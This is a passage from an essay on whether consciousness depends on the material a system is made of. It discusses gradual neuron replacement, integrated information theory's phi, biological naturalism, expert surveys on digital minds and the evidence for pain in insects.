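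Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that unnoticed dancing is absurd. He argues that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are identical, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. He and Chalmers agree about what the person would report but disagree about how much it should trouble us. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers once considered the dancing argument the better of his two but now prefers the fading one.

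### People who are wrong about their own experience

Some people really are this badly wrong. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, yet they insist that they can see. If the woman's "seven" is no stranger than that, it is only a weak objection to the view that her experience fades.

Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired reasoning, and that someone in that state might as easily believe he was Napoleon. The woman at step 50 reasons well. But Ned Block, whose objection Mogensen reports, thinks that if her pain has faded, something is plainly wrong with her, because her introspection is faulty. Chalmers calls her healthy because her organisation is unchanged, which assumes that organisation is what matters.

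Block's objection is a good one. Our evidence that sane people are roughly right about their feelings comes entirely from people with living brains, in whom biological material has always performed the brain's functions. Extending that evidence to a half-silicon brain is natural, but a biological naturalist can refuse to do so without contradicting any observation. They then lose a simple explanation of why the woman keeps saying "seven". They have to accept that her pain once helped to explain why she said it, and that she later went on saying it without the pain.

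In Searle's more frightening version, the patient notices the loss. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." His beliefs about his experience are true but have no effect on what he does.

Chalmers's answer to this is convincing. As with the scanned copy, the patient could notice a loss only if some processing changed, and neither the remaining neurons nor the chips are doing anything new. Searle also imagined that the chips might gradually paralyse the patient. Real chips could do that, but they would then have failed to preserve his organisation, so the principle wouldn't apply to him.

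### Theories that accept the fading

Some supporters of integrated information theory accept what Chalmers finds incredible. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) traces the consequences of the version defended by Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch. On that version, phi gradually falls as digital neurons take over, and is negligible by the end. In the paper's example, the patient believes the theory, yet he would keep insisting that he was conscious long after it implied that he had almost no experience left.

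*The Problem with Phi* quotes Tononi's answer that whether a system is conscious "cannot be decided based on its input-output behavior only". This is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test. *Falsification and consciousness* argues that if researchers could swap one system for another that gives identical reports but that a theory classifies differently, the theory would conflict with the reports from at least one of them. The paper finds this problem in almost all current theories, not just IIT. Still, a supporter of IIT who trusts reports from ordinary brains needs a reason to stop trusting them partway through the replacement, and the main reason available is the theory itself.

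### A borderline stretch in the middle

Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading. Suppose experience is a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing carrying it is a brain. At step 50 there may be no fact about whether the woman still has her original pain, but she definitely isn't having a weaker one. So there is no step at which she definitely feels a pain of 3.5 and calls it seven.

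Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that experience can have borderline cases. Mogensen offers a second defence for those who insist on a sharp boundary. If someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes equally bright socks until it can no longer be read. The woman's brain might carry "severe pain" in the same way, so that the pain stays just as severe until the whole experience disappears at once. Since she attends to the pain and not to the machinery that carries it, we shouldn't expect her to notice the machinery wearing out.

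The difficulty arises if the surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that handle pain. It seems that a biological theorist should then expect her to lose her pain but keep her sight and hearing. She would still say "seven", and would be just as wrong as Joe. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On that assumption, her pain survives as long as the whole still counts as a brain, even though chips have replaced the pain circuits. Mogensen regards this assumption as the weakest part of the reply. It has some independent support, but the biological theorist must then accept that silicon can carry severe pain if enough neurons surround it.

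### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

All of this assumes a chip that does everything a neuron does, and Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that one is possible. Neurons do more than receive and send pulses, though philosophers tend to imagine them as switches that do just that. They also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes and can reach cells they have no synapse with. They change as they work, so the same input may have a different effect an hour later. Some of the molecules they use as signals, such as ATP, also supply their energy, which makes it hard to separate signalling from metabolism. Glial cells called astrocytes regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

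A replacement would have to do all this as fast as a cell does and in the same space. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computing. She concludes that a neuron's functions severely limit what could perform them, perhaps so severely that only something very like a neuron could.

Existing hardware reproduces a few of these functions. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a silicon circuit from 1991 that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of pulses as a neuron from the cortex. In 2020 another team connected an artificial device to living cells that release dopamine, and the strength of the connection changed in response to the dopamine. That device is still very far from a part that a surgeon could replace a neuron with.

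Cao says explicitly that her argument is compatible with the principle of organisational invariance. Under this principle, if two systems share an organisation, they share their experiences, which could be true even if only living brains ever had the organisation in question. But if Cao is right, the principle would give us less reason to expect feeling in silicon. A silicon brain might feel nothing because it couldn't do what a brain does, and we would never learn whether silicon itself prevents feeling.

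Cao's argument also wouldn't show that running the scanned copy is impossible. A chip among living cells has to absorb and release real gas, and it has to work as fast as the cells around it. In a program, simulated nitric oxide only has to affect other simulated cells, and the whole simulation can run slowly. So engineers might be able to build a detailed emulation even if surgeons couldn't replace even one neuron. There is a further dispute about whether such a program has the brain's organisation or only describes it.

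Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, makes the more radical objection that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes no sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes might be slightly out of step. These differences accumulate as the surgeons replace more neurons, so we have no reason to think experience stays the same.

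Chalmers has replied that noise in the brain already makes a neuron's response to a signal vary within a range, so a chip that stays within that range does as well as the neuron reliably could. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' own activity permanently alters them, so small departures can compound over time.

He is probably right that no chip would match a neuron exactly, but the argument doesn't need an exact match. If the woman's brain works almost as it did before, a slight change in her pain would be unsurprising. But if she lost all her pain, she would still calmly and wrongly report a seven. His objection is stronger if chips could pass on the right pulses but leave out something else that matters. He suspects that felt experience depends partly on the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, which involve ion movements too weak to trigger a pulse. Chips might lose these rhythms with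 little effect on what she says. He presents this as a conjecture, and grants that doubts about duplicates don't by themselves show that the biological details matter.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using gradual replacement as a test of whether chips can support consciousness. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes the procedure. Doctors temporarily suppress a small region of someone's brain and let a chip take over its work. The person then checks whether any part of their experience has disappeared. If not, the doctors move on to the next region. If so, they stop and try a better chip, and only a long run of failures would suggest that silicon itself is at fault. Schneider doesn't expect chips to match neurons in every detail, but wants to know whether a coarser match is enough to preserve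 experience.

She proposes the test because she wouldn't trust a fully silicon person who claimed to be conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel ask why she should trust someone who is one chip away from that state, or twenty. They imagine a brain in which one region produces the feeling of thirst and another checks whether the feeling is there. If a chip replaces the thirst region and sends the usual signals, the checking region will still signal that the person feels thirsty, whether or not the feeling is there. They say the test has an audience problem, because people who already trust silicon don't need it and people who distrust silicon shouldn't be reassured by a pass.

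If the test failed, the engineers would learn that they had left something out, just as they would if the scanned copy complained. A pass shows that the chip works well, which someone like Schneider was willing to accept from the start.

Thousands of people use cochlear implants and say that they hear, but this doesn't amount to a chip test. The implant does the work of damaged cells in the inner ear by turning sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve, and living tissue still does everything from the nerve onwards. The users' reports show that artificial signals can cause experience in a living brain, which nobody disputes. Experimental memory prostheses stimulate the brain itself, in the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories. But they assist living neurons rather than replace them, and people with severe damage to the hippocampus are still conscious. A chip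 test would require a device that does the whole job of a region that plausibly produces experience, while the living tissue there is inactive.

### Slow replacement and sudden scanning

People often find slow replacement less alarming than a scan that destroys the brain. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) challenges the idea that a stream of consciousness could depend on the rate of replacement when every rate produces the same physical result. The paper is about personal survival, but its point is stronger when applied to feeling. On most theories, feeling depends only on a system's present state, so a hundred replacements that end with the same chips in the same states would result in the same amount of pain whether they took ten years or ten seconds.

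In practice, replacing a brain slowly and replacing it all at once would give different results. Over ten years the woman's remaining neurons would adapt to the chips, and surgeons could find and correct faults. The slowly replaced brain might therefore work better, and that could affect what it feels. But this effect would come from how the brain works, so if a sudden copy worked equally well, there would be equal reason to think it feels.

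Chalmers admits that the switch in his second argument can't join circuits that run at very different speeds, and a brain-sized simulation currently runs far slower than a brain. He proposes speeding up or slowing down one of the systems before comparing them. This doesn't rule out that speed alone alters experience, though he thinks that would be an arbitrary way for nature to work.

The argument applies to the scanned copy even if nobody undergoes the operation. It requires only a series of possible systems that connects the woman's brain to the program, all sharing her brain's organisation. Her operation ends with one chip for every neuron, but the parts of a program take turns on shared processors. Chalmers extends the series to cover this case. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another. These people then gradually take over one another's jobs,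 keeping written records, until one person is doing the work of the whole brain.

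## The same brain activity carried out by people, chips or other materials

Chalmers's tiny people derive from a thought experiment that Ned Block devised as an objection to functionalism. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined giving a billion people in China two-way radios and asking each of them to do the job of one neuron for an hour. The radios connect them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display signals that everyone can see. If the right functional organisation is enough for experience, the nation as a whole should have experiences.

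Suppose the nation carries out the brain activity for one second of the woman's back pain. China has about 1.4 billion people and her brain has 86 billion neurons, so each person has to handle about sixty. If a person needs one second to work out what one neuron does in the next millisecond, her second of pain will take nearly seventeen hours, after which the artificial body will wince.

Block strongly doubted that anything but the individual people would feel something, while Daniel Dennett thought the nation would have a mind. Functionalists can point out that no single neuron is in pain either. If you were the size of a molecule and walked through the woman's brain, you would see chemicals drifting across gaps and nothing that looked like suffering, so the same intuition would count against brains. People who agree with Block can answer that each of us knows from our own case that a brain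 can feel, however unlikely that looks, but nobody has that kind of evidence about a nation. This is a fair answer, but it only gives us a reason to be unsure whether the nation feels anything.

### Four versions of one second of pain

The woman's second of pain could also run on two kinds of machine. In a conventional computer, processors fetch instructions from memory and update one batch of simulated neurons after another. Neuromorphic hardware is built more like a brain. In its purest form, it has a separate circuit for every neuron, all working at once. Many existing neuromorphic chips only partly follow this design. In Intel's Loihi, for example, each core updates its many model neurons in turn.

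The main theories give these verdicts, assuming that each version reproduces the activity accurately:

| Theory | Living brain | Nation with radios | Conventional computer | Neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Pain | Pain, spread over seventeen hours | Pain | Pain |
| Global workspace theory, on a functionalist reading | Pain, if the brain broadcasts the signal widely | The same | The same | The same |
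| Integrated information theory | Pain | None for the nation, though each person has their own experiences | Almost no experience, and only in fragments of the machine | Pain, if the physical circuits affect one another as the neurons did |
| Biological naturalism | Pain | None, because the nation is not itself an organism | None | Probably none, unless the hardware is also lifelike |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Pain | None | None | Pain only if the circuits produce fields like the brain's |

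Computational functionalism is the form of functionalism in which the organisation that matters is a computation. The table omits the midbrain view because that view is about which part of the brain matters and is neutral about what that part is made of.

The theories that rule out pain in the conventional computer do so for quite different reasons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that the properties IIT requires are neither computational nor distinctively biological, so IIT can't rule out pain on the grounds that the computer isn't alive.

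### Storms, calculators and simulated pain

John Searle argued that a simulation of something is usually not the thing itself. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he saw no reason to expect a computer model of a mind to have a mind.

Chandaria and colleagues reply that a program simulating a calculator's logic gates really does add 2 + 2. Digital money is also real money, though a digital tikka masala isn't a real tikka masala. Rain and tikka masala depend on what they are made of, whereas addition depends only on a pattern that many materials can carry. Searle's argument therefore works only if pain is more like rain than like addition, which is what the two sides disagree about.

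A program also has to do more than match the brain's activity on paper. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish four relations between a machine and a brain:

- The machine externally simulates the brain if an observer reads its numbers as standing for voltages and synapses.
- It implements the brain's computation if its physical states follow the right transitions for every relevant input, including inputs that never arrive.
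- It intrinsically realises the computation if, in addition, those states are real divisions in the machine that affect what it does when someone interferes with it.
- It duplicates the brain if it is also physically made in the same way.

A film of the woman's neurons could show every pulse correctly, but painting over one neuron in one frame wouldn't change the next frame. In an emulation, changing the variable for one neuron changes what the others do, and may change the sentence from the loudspeaker. Kanai and Ma argue that if experience depends on computation, intrinsic realisation is enough and duplication is unnecessary. The difference between the film and the emulation also answers an old objection from Hilary Putnam and others, that a clever enough code could describe a rock as running any program. The states in such a description come from the code, and prodding the rock doesn't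 change them in the way the program requires.

They add that simulated water can make a simulated body float, even though the computer stays dry. A simulated injury can likewise make the woman's simulated body limp. That doesn't help much in deciding whether she would feel pain, because nobody doubts that the simulated body would limp.

Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation has experiences must identify the structure it lacks. But whoever builds a simulation decides what to leave out, so people who think it feels should also give a reason to believe that the omissions don't matter. Supporters of IIT at least say exactly what they think is missing.

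### How IIT measures a system's power over itself

IIT starts from the idea that an experience is both informative and unified. It requires the physical system that has the experience to be informative and unified too, in a sense that can be calculated.

The calculation starts with units, such as neurons or logic gates, that can each be on or off. The present state of a group of units makes some past states and some next states more likely than others. φ (lower-case phi) measures how much of this power belongs to the group as a whole. To find it, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers every way of severing the connections between parts of the group and looks for the cut that reduces this power least. Even a group of four units has 150 possible cuts.

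Take two lamps, A and B, each of which copies what the other was doing a moment ago. Both are on, so both will certainly be on at the next step. Now cut the wire from A to B and let a coin toss decide what B does. The probability that both lamps will be on falls from 1 to 0.5. In simplified form, the damage is

probability of the next state × log₂(probability with the wire ÷ probability without it) = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit.

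IIT makes a similar comparison for the past state and uses the smaller result. Cutting the wire from B to A has just as large an effect. Since every cut has an effect, the two lamps form an integrated whole.

Suppose instead that there was never a wire from B to A. Lamp A follows an outside switch, and B copies A. Cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, because B had no influence on A, so φ is zero. φ is also zero for every feedforward system, meaning one in which signals travel in one direction and never loop back.

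IIT then applies a rule called exclusion. The woman's cortex has a value of φ, but so do the cortex minus one neuron and the cortex plus a bit of spinal cord. To avoid finding billions of overlapping people in one skull, IIT counts only the candidate with the highest φ. In particular, a system must have more φ than any of its own subsystems (Mayeux, 2026, *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*).

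Exclusion implies that the individual people have experiences but the nation of China does not, because the neurons in each person's head are far more tightly connected than the people are by radio. Strangely, if the radio network became more integrated than the brains in it, the people would lose their separate experiences, even if they kept working the radios and chatting as before.

Once a system has won this competition, a second quantity, capital Φ, measures how much experience it has. Φ adds up the system's "distinctions" (groups of units that jointly constrain a cause and an effect within the system) and the "relations" among them (the ways these causes and effects overlap). It is measured in "ibits", which weight information by probability as in the calculation above. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two networks of six units each, one with a Φ of 0.48 ibits and the other with 11,452.

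Mayeux proves that Φ can grow much faster still, using a ring of simple logic gates. Each gate turns on when an odd number of gates, counting itself and its two neighbours, were on. With forty gates, all on, Φ is more than 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. A hobbyist could probably build this ring in an afternoon. Either it would have an enormous amount of experience, or Φ doesn't measure experience. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar objection in 2014, Tononi accepted that a simple grid of gates could be conscious. His answer is consistent, but most people will see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

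### Four units and the computer that simulates them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses IIT to compare a small system with a computer that simulates it. The small system, PQRS, has four units that can each be on or off, so it has sixteen possible states. A fixed rule takes it from each state to the next. According to Chandaria and colleagues, who reproduce the example, its Φ in the chosen starting state is 391.25 ibits.

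The computer stores the rule for PQRS as a program and produces the same sequence of outputs. It has 117 units, about 29 times as many as PQRS, but its Φ is less than 6 ibits.

The difference comes from the computer's wiring. The units of PQRS act directly on one another in loops, so every cut does a lot of damage. Signals in the computer mostly run forward from one component to the next, so it is easy to find cuts that do little damage. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a physical computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it runs. Findlay and colleagues also show that their result doesn't depend on which system the computer simulates. On this view, the woman's emulation would involve almost no experience, and replacing it with tax software would make little difference.

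IIT does allow for consciousness in silicon, though. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, describes IIT as potentially more liberal about machines than its best-known rivals. The theory implies that some current systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could design others with as much consciousness as they liked. If one hospital ran the woman's file on a conventional cluster and another ran it on suitable neuromorphic hardware, both machines would produce the same complaints about her back, but according to IIT only the second would feel pain.

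Findlay and colleagues call PQRS and the computer fully functionally equivalent, but Chandaria and colleagues object that they match only in behaviour, giving the same outputs by different procedures. Most functionalists care about the procedure, so they could also say that the computer lacks whatever PQRS has, without accepting anything about phi. The example also calls for caution because a good emulation would copy much more of the brain's procedure than this computer copies of PQRS. Supporters of IIT would reply that a closer match in the software doesn't change the wiring of the chips.

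The other reason is scale. Findlay and colleagues analysed 117 units, but a modern processor has billions of transistors. The number of possible cuts grows so fast with the number of units that nobody can calculate phi for a whole processor or a whole brain. It also isn't obvious what should count as a unit. They treat each element of their networks as a unit, but in a real chip a unit could be a transistor, a logic gate or something larger. IIT's conclusion about real computers is therefore a plausible extrapolation from small examples.

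### The unfolding argument

The two hospitals raise a problem about evidence. If both copies say exactly the same things, it's hard to see what could ever confirm that only one of them is in pain. Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this worry in *The unfolding argument* (2019), which applies to IIT and to any other theory that ties consciousness to loops in a system's physical structure. It goes roughly like this:

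1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or otherwise do.
2. For any network with loops, there could be a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No test that relies on outputs can tell the two networks apart.
4. IIT implies that the looped network may be conscious and that the feedforward one is not.
5. So IIT is either false or impossible to test.

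Kanai and Ma give an example of a system small enough to check by hand. It has two units, x and y, and receives an input u at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is on if exactly one of the old x and u was on. Only x is visible from outside. If both units start off and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the pair (x, y) goes through the states (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so an observer sees x go 0, 0, 1, 0.

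The unfolded system has a new copy of x and y for each step, with each pair wired to the next. Three steps require eight units in a row. The row produces the same output, 0, 0, 1, 0, but no signal returns to a unit it has left, so φ is zero.

One reply is that an experimenter can tell the systems apart by looking inside them. In the looped system, one component plays the role of y throughout, so holding it on affects everything that follows, whereas in the row the experimenter has to hold on every copy of y separately. Kanai and Ma conclude that the systems match in behaviour and differ in mechanism. This is correct, and Doerig and colleagues never denied it. They asked how anyone could learn that this difference matters to experience, which Kanai and Ma don't answer.

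Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun published a more direct reply in 2019, objecting to treating inputs and outputs as the only legitimate evidence. Scientists can study how experience varies with the structure of ordinary human brains, find the theory that best explains the variation, and then apply it to strange systems that nobody can question about their experience. Physicists reason this way about the inside of a star.

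Nobody is going to meet an unfolded person either, because unfolding an hour of the woman's brain activity in one-millisecond steps would require 3.6 million copies of her brain. But the argument only requires that such a system be possible, and the two hospitals raise the same difficulty without any unfolding. Evidence from human brains could strongly support IIT even if IIT were wrong about which other systems feel, because that evidence would be much the same either way. Functionalists who think a program's inner workings matter for sentience have a version of this problem too.

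### The test of IIT and workspace theory in human brains

In the largest test so far of IIT against a rival, supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on predictions that would count for or against each theory, and other researchers ran the experiments. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded the participants' brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes already implanted in patients with epilepsy. IIT's supporters expected areas towards the back of the cortex to hold information about the picture, and to stay synchronised with one another, for as long as it was visible. The workspace theorists expected the front of the cortex to carry the content of the picture and to show a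 burst of activity both when it appeared and when it vanished.

The results didn't fully match either side's predictions. Some areas at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture lasted, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony that IIT's supporters expected there. The front of the cortex carried information about what kind of thing people were seeing, but little about some other features, such as which way a face was turned. The predicted burst of activity when the picture vanished was mostly absent.

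These results bear on where and when experience arises in a human brain, but the experiment couldn't test whether the material matters, because all 256 brains were living tissue. Even if all of IIT's predictions had succeeded, a functionalist could have taken that as evidence about which organisation matters and then looked for the same organisation in a program. No one measured phi itself either, so the predictions depended on further assumptions about how the theory applies to the brain.

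### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, or that it involves any mysterious force.

Seth first argues against the idea that brains only compute. He uses Alan Turing's sense of computation, in which a machine manipulates symbols by following a finite set of rules. Only the order of the steps matters, so a computation is the same whether a step takes a nanosecond or a century. But in a brain, exact timing matters too, and so do continuous electrical fields and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Seth says a computer can approximate these processes but generally can't match them exactly. On his view, if the nation takes seventeen hours to carry out one second of brain activity,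 it might already have lost something essential.

Seth's positive argument starts from how the brain regulates the body. The brain can't observe the heart or blood sugar directly. It has to predict their condition from nerve signals and hormones, correct the predictions as new signals arrive, and act to keep the body within safe limits. Seth proposes that feelings are how we experience these predictions. For example, someone whose blood sugar drops feels shaky and hungry, and eats. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, describe such feelings as control signals that help an organism stay alive.

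The woman's emulation could have a simulated heart and simulated blood sugar, and the program could make the same predictions about them that her brain made about the real ones. A biological naturalist must therefore explain why real metabolism is needed. The weaker claim is that nothing else can do the same job, which resembles Cao's doubts about replacing neurons. The stronger claim is that the living material matters even if something else could do the job. On Seth's view, a living body has something at stake because it must keep rebuilding itself or die. The emulation's software does not rebuild the chips it runs on, and the computer is unharmed if the simulated blood sugar falls to zero.

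Critics reply that this may describe how feeling arose on Earth rather than what feeling requires. Chandaria and colleagues call this the central challenge for the view. Every being that we're confident is conscious is alive, but each also has neurons, an evolutionary history, and a brain that learns and directs attention, so we can't tell from these cases alone which feature is essential. Chalmers's point about noise also weakens the objection about exactness, since a close approximation may differ from the woman's brain no more than her brain changes from one moment to the next.

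Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely on current trajectories but become more plausible as machines become more brain-like or lifelike. His argument seems a reasonable basis for doubt, but it gives much less support to a flat denial. Bekkers and Ciaunica do flatly deny machine consciousness in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, where they treat life as a requirement for being a subject at all. But they use "experience" to mean the process of living through something, so a patient under anaesthetic "experiences" losing a toe without feeling it. Even if machines lack experience in this sense, it doesn't follow that they can't feel pain, which is what matters for sentience.

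According to Chandaria and colleagues, Block's recent "meat hypothesis" is that experience may depend on the mechanisms neurons use as well as the functions they perform. It doesn't require life as such. His evidence comes partly from comb jellies, sea animals that may belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree. In at least one stage of life, their nervous system is almost entirely electrical. The animals that seem most likely to be conscious have neurons that also signal with chemicals, so the chemistry might matter. But this compares very few branches of animal life, and comb jellies differ from octopuses and mice in many other ways that could explain why they seem less likely to feel.

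### Electromagnetic field theories

A few researchers think experience occurs in the electromagnetic field that neurons produce. When many neurons fire together, their fields add up to a larger one, which can slightly affect when other neurons fire. Johnjoe McFadden proposes that consciousness is the information this field brings together. Engineers design computer chips to suppress stray fields, so on his view the emulation would feel nothing. Simulating the field in software wouldn't help, because the simulation would not produce the physical field.

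The idea could neatly explain why experience seems unified, since a field is spread through space in a way that separate neurons are not. A common objection is that people in MRI scanners still think normally in magnetic fields tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's. Defenders can reply that a steady outside field doesn't disrupt the changing pattern that the brain produces. But nobody has yet shown that altering the field changes what someone experiences while the neurons fire exactly as before, which is the evidence the theory most needs.

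### Plants and single cells

Some biologists go further than Seth and hold that all life is sentient. Arthur Reber and colleagues (2023), whose theory Chandaria and colleagues summarise, claim that every cell has a basic form of feeling, so that a bacterium swimming towards glucose finds it good. Nick Lane looks for the origin of feeling in the voltage across cell membranes, which changes when a cell runs short of energy and affects thousands of proteins at once. Defenders of plant sentience cite experiments in which Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas a short distance. The plants stopped folding their leaves in response, and still didn't fold them when dropped weeks later. Lincoln Taiz and other plant biologists replied in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019) that plants have nothing resembling the complex brains that consciousness seems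 to need. The critics have the stronger case. A simple mechanism can sense, move towards food and stop responding to a harmless stimulus without feeling anything, and someone under general anaesthetic feels no pain despite having trillions of active, responsive cells. Assuming that each cell has a tiny feeling of its own doesn't make anything these biologists have observed easier to explain, though the assumption could still be true.

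### What the experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it is that a computer system could have subjective experience. The median estimate of the chance that this is possible in principle was 90 per cent, and the most common estimate was 100 per cent. The median estimate of the chance that someone will ever create such a system was 73 per cent, and only eight people put it below 50 per cent. To keep the questions manageable, they asked only about systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

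The participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, although they expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first. Many argued that the brain seems special because of how it functions, and some cited the gradual replacement argument. Others said there was no evidence that experience requires biology. Doubters replied that computational functionalism is probably false, or that experience may need a biological substrate.

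These numbers reflect the opinions of people who already take the subject seriously. Eighteen of the 67 did research on digital minds, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds likely or important. The groups also differed on when the first digital mind would arrive. Digital minds researchers gave a median chance of about 50 per cent by 2040, while the philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics gave 35 per cent. The professional forecasters gave 15 per cent, but there were only seven of them.

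## Insects and worms: whether very small brains feel anything

Many people who doubt that the woman's copy could feel pain point to what it runs on. That objection doesn't apply to a fruit fly, whose brain is living tissue with neurons that signal chemically and wiring that is full of loops. A biological naturalist and a supporter of integrated information theory can therefore both accept that a fly may feel something. The remaining doubt is whether its roughly 140,000 neurons do enough for it to feel anything.

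### Telling pain from nociception

When you touch a hot pan, nociception (the detection of harmful stimuli) makes your hand start to pull back before you feel pain, because the spinal cord can trigger the movement by itself. The pain comes a moment later and makes you hold your hand under the tap and watch out for that pan in future. An insect that jumps off a hotplate has only shown the first reaction, so the jump alone doesn't show that it feels pain.

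Insects can show behavior that looks like despair even without a brain. Animals that receive repeated shocks they can't escape often stop trying, even when an exit opens. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, point out that decapitated cockroaches do this too.

Researchers therefore look for responses that a reflex is unlikely to explain, and for the anatomy that could produce them. The best-known checklist comes from a 2021 report by Jonathan Birch and colleagues, which led the British government to recognise octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient in law. It has eight criteria:

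| Criterion | What researchers look for | Adult bees, wasps and ants |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Cells that detect harmful stimuli | Yes |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from different senses | Yes |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Not established |
| Analgesia | Painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | Not established |
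| Motivational trade-offs | The animal weighs harm against reward | Yes |
| Flexible self-protection | It tends or guards the injured spot | Yes, since 2024 |
| Associative learning | It learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning | Yes |
| Analgesia preference | It seeks out painkillers when injured | Not established |

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the list to six orders of insects after reading more than 300 studies. Under the framework, meeting three or four criteria counts as "substantial evidence" of pain, and meeting five or six counts as "strong evidence". Adult flies and mosquitoes met six, as did cockroaches and termites, compared with five for crabs and lobsters in the 2021 report. Bees, wasps and ants met four. Butterflies and moths, and crickets and grasshoppers, met three or four, while beetles met fewer than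 three.

These scores partly reflect how much each insect has been studied. Fruit flies and cockroaches are standard laboratory animals, whereas hardly anyone has looked for signs of pain in beetles. The review found no good evidence that any insect had failed a criterion, but for many combinations of insect and criterion, nobody had run a proper test. The criteria also overlap. An animal with pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions must also have nociceptors and integrative brain regions, so one nerve pathway can satisfy three criteria.

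Some evidence counts against insect pain. In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues reported that insects with an injured foot kept using the leg as forcefully as before. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, reply that nobody had measured the force, and that wounded soldiers sometimes keep fighting too. But soldiers usually feel their wounds later. If an insect never reacted to a crushed foot, that would be good evidence that crushed feet don't hurt it.

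Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, tested the last criterion. They put a clip on one leg of some bees and cut off part of a leg in others, then offered them sugar water with and without morphine. Neither injury shifted the bees' preference towards the morphine. Crump and colleagues reasonably give this result little weight, because insects lack opioid receptors and the experiment therefore had little chance of finding an effect. Nobody has yet shown that any insect seeks out a painkiller, which would be some of the most persuasive evidence on the list.

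### Bumblebees with hot feeders, sore antennae and wooden balls

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 41 bumblebees foraged one at a time among four feeders. Two feeders always held 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group, and each pair had its own colour. After the bees had learned the layout, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

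When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating the first pair cut its share of visits from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. When the cool feeders held weaker solution, the bees visited the heated ones more. By the end, they landed on feeders without drinking about once per trip, down from two or three times. This suggests that they were choosing by remembered colour or position rather than by testing each feeder, in which case the decision happened in the brain.

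Crump and colleagues suggest that such a choice requires a "common currency" in which a bee can compare heat with sugar, and that pleasure and pain plausibly serve as that currency in humans. The second part of this argument is weaker, because a program could subtract a heat score from a sugar score and pick the larger result, and few people would think it had suffered. The statistical evidence for the trade-off was also modest, with a p-value of 0.039. The experiment rules out a simple reflex but leaves open whether the heat felt bad.

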